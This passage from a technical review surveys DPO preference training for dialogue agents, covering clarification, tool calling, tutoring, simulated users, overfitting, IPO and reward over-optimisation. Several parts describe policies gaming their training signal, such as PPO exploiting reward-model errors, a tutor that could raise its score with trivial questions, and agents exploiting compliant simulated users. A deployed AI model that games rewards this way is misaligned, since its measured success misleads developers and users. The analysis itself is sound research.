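Interactivity rose much more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, gave these scores and was told to give the highest mark only to an assistant that "asks all relevant questions". Part of the increase therefore reflects the agent asking more questions.

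Wu and colleagues took the agent they had trained on coding conversations and tested it on a different set of questions, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model. But it also sometimes asked for clarification unnecessarily, and answered only 72% of the clear questions directly, down from 90%.

Unlike the counselling experiment, this one included a test with people. Wu and colleagues recruited 201 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for paid online tasks. Each wrote a document over at least eight turns with the original model, the proactively prompted model or CollabLLM. Compared with the original model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time participants spent by 10.4%. Ratings of the original model fell between turns 6 and 9, while CollabLLM's rose.

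This is better evidence than another simulated test, because the participants had no part in labelling the pairs. All the trained versions of CollabLLM used the look-ahead reward, so the result supports that reward more than it supports DPO over other training methods. Participants also found that the assistant sometimes asked for information they had already given, a fault that matters in longer conversations.

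## How far does DPO change what an agent does across turns?

In published experiments, DPO taught agents to ask for missing details, clarify ambiguous questions and break problems into easier steps, but left some other behaviour almost unchanged. Much of this difference comes from the preference pairs used in training. DPO tends to change an agent's decision when the chosen and rejected responses represent different decisions, such as asking versus answering, but mostly improves the wording when the responses differ mainly in quality.

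### Asking for missing details

A tool-using agent handles requests by calling software functions, such as one that books a table. If the user leaves out the date, the agent should ask for it rather than invent one. If no available function can do the job, the agent should decline. In *DiaTool-DPO*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained agents at the South Korean company Kakao to make these choices.

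The preference data starts from public conversations in which the user supplies all the information the function needs. GPT-4-turbo removed details from some requests and added exchanges in which the agent asks for them. The relevant function was also deleted from some conversations, so that the right response was to decline. Each preference pair contains one conversation that suits the request and one that does not.

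| Request | Chosen conversation | Rejected conversation | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Calls the function | Asks unnecessary questions first | 5,181 |
| Complete | Calls the function | Declines | 2,652 |
| Incomplete | Asks for every missing detail, then calls the function | Invents some or all of the details | 5,181 |
| Incomplete | Asks for every missing detail, then calls the function | Declines | 2,651 |
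| Impossible | Declines | Calls a function anyway | 1,129 |

The pairs in the first row discourage the habit of asking questions whether or not they are needed, which the counselling agent showed when it asked six consecutive questions.

The loss is a variant of DMPO. For incomplete requests, the chosen conversation is usually longer than the rejected one, and for impossible requests it is shorter. Jung and colleagues argue that this gives the longer conversation a larger implicit reward simply because it has more turns. They therefore divide each turn's weight $\phi$ by $\psi$, the sum of the weights in that conversation, and subtract a constant $\rho$ from the margin:

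$$m = \beta \sum_{t} \frac{\phi(t,T_w)}{\psi(T_w)}\,\delta_t^w - \beta \sum_{t} \frac{\phi(t,T_l)}{\psi(T_l)}\,\delta_t^l - \rho$$

Subtracting $\rho$ keeps the gradient weight high until the policy separates the two conversations by a wider gap.

The team tested an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on a Korean benchmark.

| Training | Correct function calls | Asks for missing details | Declines impossible requests |
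|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 84% | 64% | 83% |
| Further fine-tuning on the chosen conversations | 46% | 81% | 91% |
| DPO with equal weights and no constant | 86% | 81% | 87% |
| DPO with the full loss | 86% | 92% | 91% |
| None (GPT-4o) | 91% | 97% | 100% |

Further fine-tuning made the agent ask as reliably as the simpler form of DPO did, but it nearly halved the share of correct function calls. Jung and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to ask by imitation but did not learn when to ask. That cannot be the whole explanation, because nearly half of the chosen conversations call the function immediately. Still, the agent kept its ability to call functions when it was trained with DPO on the same conversations.

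The published scores are all consistent with a test of 36 incomplete requests and 23 impossible ones. If those counts are right, the full loss raised the number of correct questions from 23 to 33, but correct refusals only from 19 to 21. Two of Kakao's own models also asked more reliably after DPO, rising from 69% to 83% and from 75% to 83%. Neither declined more reliably, as one fell from 91% to 83% and the other stayed at 83%. The improvement in asking is therefore convincing, but the improvement in declining could be chance, especially as the team ran each experiment once. The dataset also contains almost five times as many pairs that reject a refusal as pairs that choose one.

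DPO did not work as a substitute for the earlier fine-tuning. When Kakao's eight-billion-parameter model was trained with DPO without that step, only 31% of its function calls were correct, compared with 90% after fine-tuning alone.

### Knowing when to clarify

*Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a question with more than one possible answer. A user asks for a company's total liabilities, and the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. A fine-tuned agent gave the 2019 figure. An agent trained with the paper's method, action-based contrastive self-training (ACT), asked which year the user meant, was told 2018, and gave the right figure.

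ACT starts with pairs whose responses take opposite actions. The chosen response is the reference response from the dataset. Gemini Ultra writes a rejected response that answers where the reference response asks, or asks where it answers. Training then updates these pairs with the agent's own attempts:

1. The agent responds to the history, and a classifier decides whether it has asked or answered.
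2. If it has taken the wrong action, its response becomes the rejected one.
3. If it has correctly asked a question, a user simulator replies, and the conversation continues until the agent gives an answer.
4. If the answer is close enough to the correct one, the agent's attempt becomes the chosen side of the pair. Otherwise it becomes the rejected side.
5. DPO updates the agent on the new pair.

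The comparison included supervised fine-tuning and a common form of DPO in which Gemini Ultra, a stronger model, wrote every chosen response and Gemini Pro, a weaker model, wrote every rejected one. All three methods started from Zephyr 7B-β, an open model that had already been through general DPO training.

The results below are for questions about financial reports. The score for choosing an action weights asking and answering equally, although most of the questions need no clarification. The score for the final answer measures its overlap with the correct one. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

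| Training conversations | Score | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO, stronger model against weaker | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Choice of action | 69.0 | 59.4 | 82.2 |
| 50 | Final answer | 61.3 | 45.2 | 61.9 |
| 100 | Choice of action | 82.3 | 61.3 | 86.0 |
| 100 | Final answer | 60.3 | 31.5 | 62.0 |
| 250 | Choice of action | 86.9 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| 250 | Final answer | 63.3 | 62.5 | 65.7 |

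With little data, DPO on pairs of responses from a stronger and a weaker Gemini model performed worse than fine-tuning. The two responses in a pair don't necessarily differ in whether they ask a question or give an answer, so the agent may learn how the two models differ instead of when to ask.

Chen and colleagues also removed parts of ACT in the 50-conversation setting. Ordinary DPO on the fixed opposite-action pairs scored 74.8 for choosing an action, which beat fine-tuning. Adding the agent's own responses raised this to 81.4. Simulating the rest of the conversation added less than a point to that score, but it helped the agent use the information it had asked for, raising the score for answers given after a clarifying question from 50.1 to 57.2. When the team assigned the actions in each pair at random, the score for choosing an action fell to 63.2.

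ACT's advantage over fine-tuning shrank as the training data grew. On a task in which the agent writes database queries, 43.6% of queries returned the right result after ACT training on 50 conversations, compared with 21.9% after fine-tuning on the same number. With 250 conversations, the figures were 52.3% and 51.0%. Fine-tuning on 14,000 conversations reached 63.1%, but the team did not test ACT on that much data. The experiment supports using ACT when there are few training examples.

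Prompting a larger model was also competitive with ACT. Given ten example conversations and no training, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored between 81.4 and 85.7 for choosing an action on the financial questions, depending on the prompt. Those scores are close to ACT's when it was trained on 50 to 100 conversations. On the database task, Gemini wrote more correct queries than any version of ACT.

### Tutoring one step at a time

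Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, trained a mathematics tutor to write messages that students are likely to answer correctly. At each point in a tutoring dialogue, they collected a human tutor's message and alternatives from GPT-4o and two smaller Llama models. Each candidate received the score

$$s = \lambda y + (1-\lambda)\, r$$

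where $y$ is the probability of a correct reply according to a separate model of the student, and $r$ is GPT-4o's rating of the teaching, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The rating covers matters such as identifying the student's mistake and withholding the answer. The team set $\lambda$ to 0.5 and paired candidates whose scores differed by more than 0.1, which produced 9,662 pairs. The eight-billion-parameter agent first learned to imitate GPT-4o's messages and then trained on the pairs with DPO.

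| Tutor | Predicted chance of a correct reply | Teaching, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Human tutors | 45% | 6.97 |
| Llama, prompted | 43% | 7.20 |
| Llama, fine-tuned on human tutors | 47% | 4.73 |
| Llama, fine-tuned on GPT-4o | 47% | 8.93 |
| Llama, fine-tuned on GPT-4o, then DPO | 65% | 9.37 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 49% | 9.40 |

DPO did much better than prompting or imitation on the predicted chance of a correct student reply, mainly because the DPO tutor set more manageable tasks. In one dialogue, a student was working out the profit on strawberries that a seller bought by the dozen and sold by the half dozen. GPT-4o worked out the profit on half a dozen and told the student to recalculate the total. The DPO tutor asked only what half a dozen had cost, which meant dividing 50 by 2. The student model predicted an 84% chance of a correct reply to the DPO tutor's message, compared with 59%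 for GPT-4o's.

Breaking a problem into steps can be good teaching, but a tutor could also raise this score by asking trivial questions that teach students nothing. The teaching rating discourages this, and Scarlatos and colleagues found that the tutor's tasks usually involved more than simple arithmetic. It would be better to test whether students can later solve similar problems alone. The team recommends this but had no access to real students, and even the original dialogues used GPT-3.5 to play the students.

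The same student model scored the training candidates and the finished tutor, so some of the gain may come from fitting that model's errors. In a small independent check, two university students ranked messages from three tutors at 50 points in the dialogues. The DPO tutor's average rank was 1.75, ahead of the human tutors at 2.12 and GPT-4o at 2.13. These differences were statistically significant, but the raters hardly agreed with each other, with a rank correlation of 0.06, where 1 means full agreement and 0 means none.

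### Moving between small talk and a task

People booking a hotel sometimes start chatting about an earlier holiday, and a good agent joins in before returning to the booking. Yoon, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Task-Oriented and Chitchat Dialogues*, built a dataset of such conversations, called TACT, and fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on it. For DPO, they paired the fine-tuned agent's responses with GPT-4o mini's. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the better response in each pair according to how sensible, specific and interesting it was, and how natural any change of subject seemed. This produced 3,009 pairs.

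The table shows how many times per dialogue the agent successfully switched between chat and task, and how many times it successfully returned to the one it had left. The last column shows the share of comparisons in which Gemini chose the agent's small talk over GPT-4o's.

| Method | Successful changes | Successful returns | Preferred to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no examples | 0.374 | 0.099 | – |
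| GPT-4o, four examples | 0.865 | 0.652 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.300 | 0.856 | 23.2% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 1.322 | 0.859 | 40.9% |

Yoon and colleagues credit DPO with notable gains in handling transitions, but the number of transitions hardly changed. Fine-tuning had already taught the agent when to change and when to return to the task, and DPO improved what it said. The fine-tuned agent had little room for improvement because it averaged 1.300 successful changes out of 1.322 attempted per dialogue. The preference pairs also compared the quality of single responses, not whether the agent returned to the task.

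Human raters, like Gemini, judged the DPO agent favourably. They preferred it to GPT-4o in more than 70% of 77 dialogues, although they could not mark a tie on a single criterion and did not compare the DPO agent with the fine-tuned agent. A successful return did not necessarily resume the user's earlier request. Only 34% of the DPO agent's returns did so, and the rest began a different request.

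### Does reinforcement learning do better?

Few studies compare DPO directly with reinforcement learning. CollabLLM does, and neither PPO nor DPO was better on every task. The starting points were unequal, because PPO continued from the fine-tuned agent, whereas the second stage of DPO continued from an agent that had already completed the first.

PPO and the second DPO stage were similarly efficient. Wu and colleagues report that the untrained model generated about 2,490 tokens per document-writing conversation, and that both methods reduced this to 2,000. In mathematics, the total fell from 3,400 to 2,590 with PPO and 2,370 with DPO. The first DPO stage, which used fixed pairs, did not always beat supervised fine-tuning. In mathematics, it scored 50 for interactivity, compared with 58 for supervised fine-tuning.

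Goal-oriented preference optimisation (GOPO) sounds like a form of DPO but is a reinforcement learning method that does not train on preference pairs. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Strategy and Execution in Task-Focused Dialogue via Goal-Oriented Preference Optimization*, developed it for customer service in online shops. One agent selects a sequence of up to five skills from a fixed list, and another writes a reply that follows the sequence. The first agent's reward depends on how closely its sequence matches one that a teacher prepared in advance:

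$$R = \frac{\text{DCG}(P)}{\text{DCG}(T)}$$

Here $P$ is the agent's sequence and $T$ is the teacher's. Discounted cumulative gain (DCG) adds up the relevance of the selected skills, giving more weight to those in earlier positions. GPT-4 rates the second agent's replies.

The main measure, task-focused sequential engagement, adds up the tasks completed in a conversation, with less credit when they take more turns. The scores below are for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model.

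| Training | Shop dialogues (Mgshop) | General task dialogues (MultiWOZ) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.745 | 0.613 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.836 | 0.702 |
| PPO | 0.858 | 0.750 |
| GOPO | 0.924 | 0.754 |

Fine-tuning produced the largest gain on both datasets. GOPO clearly improved on PPO on Mgshop but barely did so on MultiWOZ. Xu and colleagues object that DPO learns from static preferences and ignores business results such as purchases, but their own training rewards agreement with a teacher and approval from GPT-4. Their results support planning a strategy separately from writing the reply. Because they did not include DPO in the comparison, the results are not evidence that GOPO would beat it.

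### DPO in released models

Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2025), in *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report*, compared DPO with PPO while developing an 11-billion-parameter Polish model. They trained a Polish reward model and used it for PPO, but this gave no improvement over DPO. They publish no scores for this comparison, so the size of any difference is unknown, and a better reward model might have changed the result. The finding helps explain their choice of DPO, but it is weak evidence about which algorithm is better.

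The team also tried three other preference methods and settled on DPO-Positive, which adds a penalty when the chosen response becomes less probable than under the reference model. Their 72,000 preference examples included multi-turn conversations. Most of the preparation was quality control. Large models scored every response from 0 to 10, the software discarded pairs whose scores differed by less than two points, and people reviewed the remaining pairs. If the rejected response had the higher score, the software swapped the labels.

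The training was meant to shape style, including dialogue format, headings and storytelling. The report's general Polish benchmarks therefore give little evidence of how far DPO changes an agent's decisions during a conversation.

Other developers of open models continue to train on preference pairs. The 2026 reports on LLM-jp-4 and on Bilibili's Index SLM both describe how their teams built these pairs. These examples show that the approach is still in use, but not how common it is among the largest commercial models.

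### How the simulated user affects the result

An agent's score in a simulated conversation depends on the simulated user as well as on the agent. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) studied this in *DIAL*, using conversations from Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. General-purpose models that were only prompted to play a user were unrealistically compliant, and the chatbot's messages to them contained far fewer problems than its messages to real people.

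Direct iterative adversarial learning (DIAL) makes the simulated users more realistic. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model first learns to imitate real users from as many as 160,000 sessions. The procedure then repeats these steps:

1. The simulator talks with the chatbot, and a second model, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the simulated sessions from real ones.
2. In each simulated session, the software finds the two user messages that did most to make the session look artificial.
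3. The simulator writes eight alternatives to each of them, and the discriminator scores how much each alternative adds to the session's realism.
4. DPO trains the simulator to prefer the most realistic alternative to one that makes the session look less real.

DPO thus trains the simulated user here and leaves the chatbot alone.

Zhu and colleagues ran the simulators with 14 versions of the chatbot and compared the results with real conversations. A useful simulator should reveal more problems in the versions that give real users more trouble. It should also reveal the same kinds of problem that real users have. The team measured this second match by KL divergence, where a lower value means a closer match.

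| Simulated user | Correlation with real problem rates | Divergence in kinds of problem |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.48 | 1.57 |
| Llama, prompted | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| DIAL, one round | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| DIAL, two rounds | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| DIAL, three rounds | 0.78 | 0.15 |

Fourteen chatbots are too few for precise correlations. A standard 95% confidence interval around 0.82 runs from about 0.51 to 0.94, so the ranking of the simulators is uncertain. Other evidence supports the same ranking, however. When people saw a real session beside a simulated one, they identified the real one 67% of the time for the fine-tuned simulator and 55% of the time after three rounds of DIAL, compared with 50% for guessing.

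The team also varied the simulated user on MultiWOZ, a benchmark of tasks such as hotel bookings, while keeping the agent the same. The agent succeeded in 98.3% of conversations with the fine-tuned user and 93.0% with the user trained for three rounds of DIAL. Zhu and colleagues suggest that less realistic users inflate success by going along with whatever the agent does. The benchmark's scoring method supports this, because the software counts a conversation as successful when the simulator marks it complete, without checking the agent's replies against the database. But there is no success rate with real users, so the lower figure may not be more accurate.

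A five-point difference matters when the reported effect of training is about as large. In CollabLLM, for example, the two stages of DPO raised the share of mathematics problems solved by 5.5 points. The comparison between methods is still fair if every agent talks to the same simulator, unless one agent has learned to exploit it.

That danger is greater when the simulator is also used to make the training data. ACT and Preference Tree Optimization each used the same simulator for training and testing. A compliant simulated patient might continue pleasantly after a confrontational reply that would make a real patient leave, and the judge would then have little reason to reject that reply. A more realistic simulator could in principle produce better preference pairs, but Zhu and colleagues leave training agents with DIAL users to future work.

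### Long sessions and unfamiliar users

None of the studies of tool use, clarification, tutoring or small talk measured whether the trained behaviour fades during a session. The Kakao benchmark supplies a correct history before every response, so the agent never has to recover from its own mistakes. ACT's simulated conversations end when the agent answers the question, and Scarlatos and colleagues scored the tutor one message at a time. The small-talk dialogues average about 15 turns, but the scores are totals for each dialogue and do not separate early turns from late ones.

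The CollabLLM user study comes closer, because ratings of the trained agent rose in the later turns. But the ratings measure satisfaction, not how often the agent kept asking useful questions. The sessions in Preference Tree Optimization lasted longer, but each questionnaire covered a whole session.

CollabLLM also provides the best evidence that a behaviour carries over to new users, since the agent trained with a simulated user and then helped real people. The other evidence is weak. SDPO's agent improved with both reported conversation partners, but both had appeared in its training data. Jung and colleagues present English examples from their tool-using agent but report no scores for them. None of these experiments trained an agent with cooperative users and then tested it separately on resistant ones.

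The small-talk study gives reason for caution because its fine-tuned agent rarely succeeded in returning to chat after a task interrupted it. On a second set of dialogues, the agent successfully returned to a task after chat 0.985 times per dialogue. It tried to return to chat after a task about as often, but succeeded only 0.037 times. Yoon and colleagues link this weakness to their training data, in which the user usually makes the switch to small talk. They did not repeat this analysis for the DPO agent.

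## Why can DPO overfit when there is no reward model?

An agent that works well with one group of users and badly with another may have overfitted to its training pairs. Any method that learns from limited data can overfit, but Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) argue in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO is especially prone to overfitting because it skips the reward model. When one response beats another in every comparison in the data, neither the DPO loss nor $\beta$ limits how far training can push their probabilities apart.

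### When one response always wins

Suppose every client would rather hear the open question about the beers than the advice to keep alcohol out of the house. The argument then takes three steps:

1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, no finite gap in reward produces a preference of 100%, so the gap between the rewards of the question and the advice, $r_w - r_l$, must be infinite.
2. The best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of asking the question by $e^{(r_w - r_l)/\beta}$.
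3. An infinite gap divided by any $\beta$ is still infinite, so the best policy never gives the advice.

The table shows how often the best policy gives the advice if the reference model gives each reply half of the time.

| People who prefer the question | $\beta$ = 10 | $\beta$ = 1 | $\beta$ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 47% | 20% | 1 in a million |
| 99% | 39% | 1% | 1 in $10^{20}$ |
| 99.9% | 33% | 0.1% | 1 in $10^{30}$ |
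| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With $\beta$ at 10, the penalty keeps the probability of the advice at 33% even when 999 out of 1,000 people prefer the question. If all 1,000 prefer it, the penalty has no effect.

The cause is how the Bradley-Terry model converts preferences into rewards. Raising the share of people who prefer a response from 50% to 73% adds one point of reward, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.6%. The reward therefore has no upper limit as the share approaches 100%. In this example, however, the KL divergence from the reference model reaches at most $\log 2$, or 0.69, when the policy always asks the question.

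### Unanimous results from very little data

People rarely agree completely, so true preferences of 100% are uncommon, but small samples often look unanimous. If 80% of people prefer the question, it wins all of three comparisons with a probability of $0.8^3$, or about 0.51. Most preference datasets contain even fewer comparisons per pair. According to *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024), developers can usually expect one label per pair, or at most a few, and a single label always makes the result unanimous.

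When the label is right and $\beta$ is 0.1, a true preference of 80% already multiplies the odds of the question by about a million, so an infinite factor would hardly change what users see. The harm comes from the 20% of cases in which the single vote goes to the advice, because minimising the loss then raises the odds of the worse response without limit.

Fisch and colleagues prove a general version of this result, assuming that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy has a separate parameter for every response. For any positive $\beta$, the DPO loss then approaches its minimum only as the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one go to infinity. Changing $\beta$ can slow the approach but not change this limit. The odds can grow this way even while the chosen responses lose nearly all their probability, which is a separate problem.

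The argument is weaker for a language model, which has no separate number for each response. Suppose 100 clients send nearly the same message, and the question wins in 80 of the pairs and the advice in 20. If the policy treats the 100 histories alike, the loss is lowest at a margin of $\log 4$, or 1.39, which matches the 80% preference. The policy can fit all 100 votes only by using incidental details, such as a client's job or spelling, to tell the histories apart. The risk of overfitting therefore depends on how much the model memorises, which tends to increase with its size and the number of passes through the data.

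Training also stops long before the margin becomes infinite. At a margin of 5, the gradient weight is only 0.007. The loss itself does not limit the margin, so the actual limit comes from the learning rate, the number of steps and the sharing of parameters between responses.

### Does a reward model act as a brake?

RLHF starts from the same preference labels as DPO but is more robust to overfitting. Azar and colleagues attribute this to reward models underfitting in practice. Developers regularise these models, which keeps the rewards finite even when the labels are unanimous. The policy then stays closer to the reference model. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model to regularise.

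Suppose a reward model ends up scoring the question 3 points higher than the advice. The best RLHF policy then multiplies the odds of the question over the advice by $e^{3/\beta}$. This is about 20 when $\beta$ is 1, but about $10^{13}$ when $\beta$ is 0.1, so the protection against overfitting can be very weak.

A policy that DPO has trained to a margin of 3 also has these odds. The two methods minimise the same loss, and a reward model that kept training on unanimous pairs would also produce ever larger gaps. In an appendix, Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF have the same best policy whenever the reward-model loss has a minimum at finite rewards, even if people's choices do not follow the Bradley-Terry model. Any protection against overfitting must therefore come from how developers build and train the reward model, or from the reinforcement learning that follows.

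Fisch and colleagues separated these two possibilities. They first trained a reward model $r_\phi$ on the preference data. They then trained the policy on a fixed set of responses, without reinforcement learning, so that the gap in its implicit rewards matched the gap in the reward model's scores:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distil}} = \Big[\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_1) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_2)\big) - \big(r_\phi(x,y_1) - r_\phi(x,y_2)\big)\Big]^2$$

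This method, called reward model distillation, did about as well as DPO when the preference data were unbiased and significantly better when they were biased, particularly in a cautious version that optimised for the worst case among several reward models. This is good evidence that an explicit reward model can help when the data are biased, even without reinforcement learning.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, show that a reward model can also do harm. In their analysis, which assumes unlimited data, RLHF does at least as well as DPO if the reward model can represent people's true preferences but the policy is too limited to represent the best behaviour. DPO does at least as well as RLHF if the policy can represent the best behaviour but the reward model cannot represent people's true preferences, because the reward model's errors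 carry over to the policy.

They tested both predictions with GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019, using another model's scores as the true reward. The version of DPO they used sampled new pairs during training. RLHF did better than DPO when they froze half of the policy's layers and gave RLHF the true reward. DPO did better when they trained the whole policy but only the last part of the reward model.

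Shi and colleagues also trained a reward model and a DPO policy from the same starting model on between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs. This experiment is more relevant to dialogue agents because several of the dialogue datasets described earlier are in this range, including SDPO's 1,019 pairs. As the number of pairs fell, the reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward on both general quality and safety. They argue that a reward model has an easier task because it only scores finished responses, while a policy has to express the same preference through the probability of each token, which also depends on what is likely to follow.

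Azar and colleagues are right that regularising a reward model can limit overfitting, but having a reward model does not guarantee that a model won't overfit. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), PPO exploited errors in its reward model so severely that it did worse than DPO. Baldo and colleagues' counselling agent also over-optimised despite its reward model.

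### A loss with a finite target

Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the unlimited reward with a win rate. The win rate is the probability that people prefer a response to one drawn at random from the source of the training responses. It cannot exceed 1, so the KL penalty always has some effect. IPO also does not need the Bradley-Terry model.

Let $\delta^w$ and $\delta^l$ be the changes in the log-probabilities of the chosen and the rejected response since the start of training. The IPO loss for one pair is

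$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\delta^w - \delta^l - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

Training moves the difference between the two changes towards $1/(2\beta)$, which corresponds to a margin of 0.5. If the difference exceeds this target, training reduces it.

In the worked example of DPO, with $\beta$ at 0.1, the log-probability of the question rose by 3 and that of the advice fell by 7, a difference of 10. DPO would keep widening this difference, whereas IPO would reduce it to its target of 5.

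The case of two responses has an exact solution. Suppose the reference model gives the question and the advice equally often, and everyone prefers the question. Against a random draw from the reference model, the question ties half of the time and wins the other half. Counting a tie as half a win, its win rate is 0.75 and the advice's is 0.25. Putting this gap of 0.5 into the formula for the best policy gives the question a probability of $\sigma(0.5/\beta)$.

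| $\beta$ | Probability of the question, IPO | Probability of the question, DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.51 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 1 |

With IPO, $\beta$ controls how far the policy moves even when the preference is unanimous. But at $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting for DPO, the two methods give almost the same result. A developer who switches to IPO without raising $\beta$ may gain little protection in a case like this.

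Azar and colleagues also trained small policies on three responses, A, B and C. The dataset had three comparisons, in which A beat B, B beat C and A beat C. They trained each policy, which had one adjustable number per response, for 18,000 steps and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. At every value of $\beta$ they tested, DPO ended with a policy that always gave A.

IPO stayed close to the reference model when $\beta$ was large. With a uniform reference model and a $\beta$ of 1, the IPO loss for these three comparisons is lowest when A, B and C have probabilities of 45%, 32% and 23%. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the probabilities are 96%, 3% and 0.1%. The experiment confirms the mathematics, but it did not use a language model, and Azar and colleagues left tests on language models to future work.

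### Quality rises, then falls

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues ran the comparison on language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using about 92,000 preference pairs. Besides DPO and IPO, they tested sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), whose loss is $\max(0, 1-m)$, where $m$ is the pair's margin. Once $m$ reaches 1, the loss is zero and the pair has no further effect.

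For each model size and loss, the team tried seven values of $\beta$ and trained for one epoch. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each model's summaries of 256 unseen posts with the summaries in the dataset. The team also measured the KL divergence from the reference model at four points during training and at the end.

All three losses produced over-optimisation. As the divergence increased, the win rate rose to a peak and then fell. A formula that earlier researchers had found for RLHF fitted the results well:

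$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

Here $R$ is the win rate, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the results. If $b$ is positive, the win rate peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and declines beyond it. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the data support a rise and fall more strongly than this particular formula.

Model size mattered a great deal. The smallest model drifted furthest from the reference model and began to get worse almost immediately. At 6.9 billion parameters, the decline was milder, and IPO showed little or no decline. IPO also ended with a lower divergence than the other losses at the same $\beta$, even though the team's version had a target margin of 1 instead of 0.5 and so allowed twice as much change per pair as the original.

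With a loose limit on the divergence, the 6.9-billion-parameter models generally did best after a quarter of the data, then got worse as the divergence continued to grow. Repeated exposure, the usual cause of memorisation, can't explain this decline because the models had not yet seen any pair twice.

Neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward on preference pairs showed whether a model wrote good summaries, so a developer who watched only these numbers would have missed the decline.

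The experiments used one summarisation task and models that are small by current standards. The team also tested DPO and SLiC on a two-billion-parameter Gemma model with Anthropic's dialogue dataset and found a similar rise and fall. That experiment extends the result to assistant replies, but it did not measure how quality changes over a whole conversation.

### Why IPO is only a partial cure

Something besides unlimited margins must contribute to over-optimisation. SLiC's loss provides no incentive to push a margin beyond 1, yet SLiC over-optimised about as much as DPO, and IPO did so in the smaller models.

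Rafailov and colleagues point to responses that appear in no preference pair. All three losses depend only on the difference between the two responses in each pair. Suppose the dataset compares the question and the advice twice, and each wins once. The loss is lowest when training leaves the odds between them unchanged, whatever their combined probability. A policy could therefore give nearly all its probability to a third reply, such as a rambling story about beer, without increasing the loss. The same is true of IPO, because its target also depends only on the pair.

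To test whether this happens in training, the team built a small artificial task with a single preference in the dataset, where they could calculate the probability of every possible sequence. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the data, whether $\beta$ was 0.01, 0.1 or 0.5. One preference is extremely little data, but real datasets also cover only a tiny fraction of possible replies.

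Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, explain why the restraint weakens during training. Near the starting point, where every margin $m$ is zero, any of these losses $f(m)$ that is smooth there is approximately

$$f(m) \approx f(0) + f'(0)\,m + \tfrac{1}{2} f''(0)\,m^2$$

The middle term widens the margin, and the squared term limits it. If the current policy generated both responses, the squared term has the same effect on average as a KL penalty. With a fixed dataset, this holds only while the policy stays close to the reference model that generated the responses. As the policy moves away, the squared term constrains it on responses it now rarely generates, but not on those it has started to generate. The formula is exact for IPO, but the squared term still constrains the policy only on responses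 in the dataset.

Nguyen and colleagues compared the direction of this restraint with that of a true KL penalty in an example with four possible responses. The two directions agreed when $\beta$ was large but could be opposite when $\beta$ was very small.

Their remedy multiplies the loss for each pair by how much more or less probable its responses have become:

$$w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} \times \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

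In the worked example, the changes of +3 and −7 give a weight of $e^{-4}$, or 0.02, so the pair would have almost no effect on the policy. A cap prevents very large weights from destabilising training. Nguyen and colleagues report that this reduced over-optimisation, especially with weak regularisation. Their proof assumes that the reference model wrote the responses, which is untrue when a counsellor or a stronger model wrote the chosen one. Sampling new responses from the current policy would avoid the problem more directly, but it takes more resources.

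### Length, style and other shortcuts

A policy can also fit the pairs through a shortcut, such as the opening "It sounds like" in the earlier counselling example. Suppose 80% of the chosen replies and 20% of the rejected ones begin this way, and the opening is unrelated to anything else in the replies. When only one reply in a pair has this opening, that reply is the chosen one 94% of the time, or odds of 16 to 1.

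If the policy learns only this feature, the loss is lowest when the opening adds $\log 16$, or 2.8, to a reply's implicit reward. With $\beta$ at 0.1, this makes a reply with the opening about a trillion ($16^{10}$) times more probable relative to one without it. The agent then uses the opening in practically every reply, although only most of the chosen replies had it.

Length is the best-studied shortcut. Rafailov and colleagues measured how well the length of a model's own responses predicted their implicit reward. Length explained more of the reward in the one-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones, and more when a strict KL penalty left little room for change. They suggest that a model with limited capacity relies more on simple features. If so, a strict KL penalty may keep an agent close to the reference model but make superficial habits a larger share of what changes.

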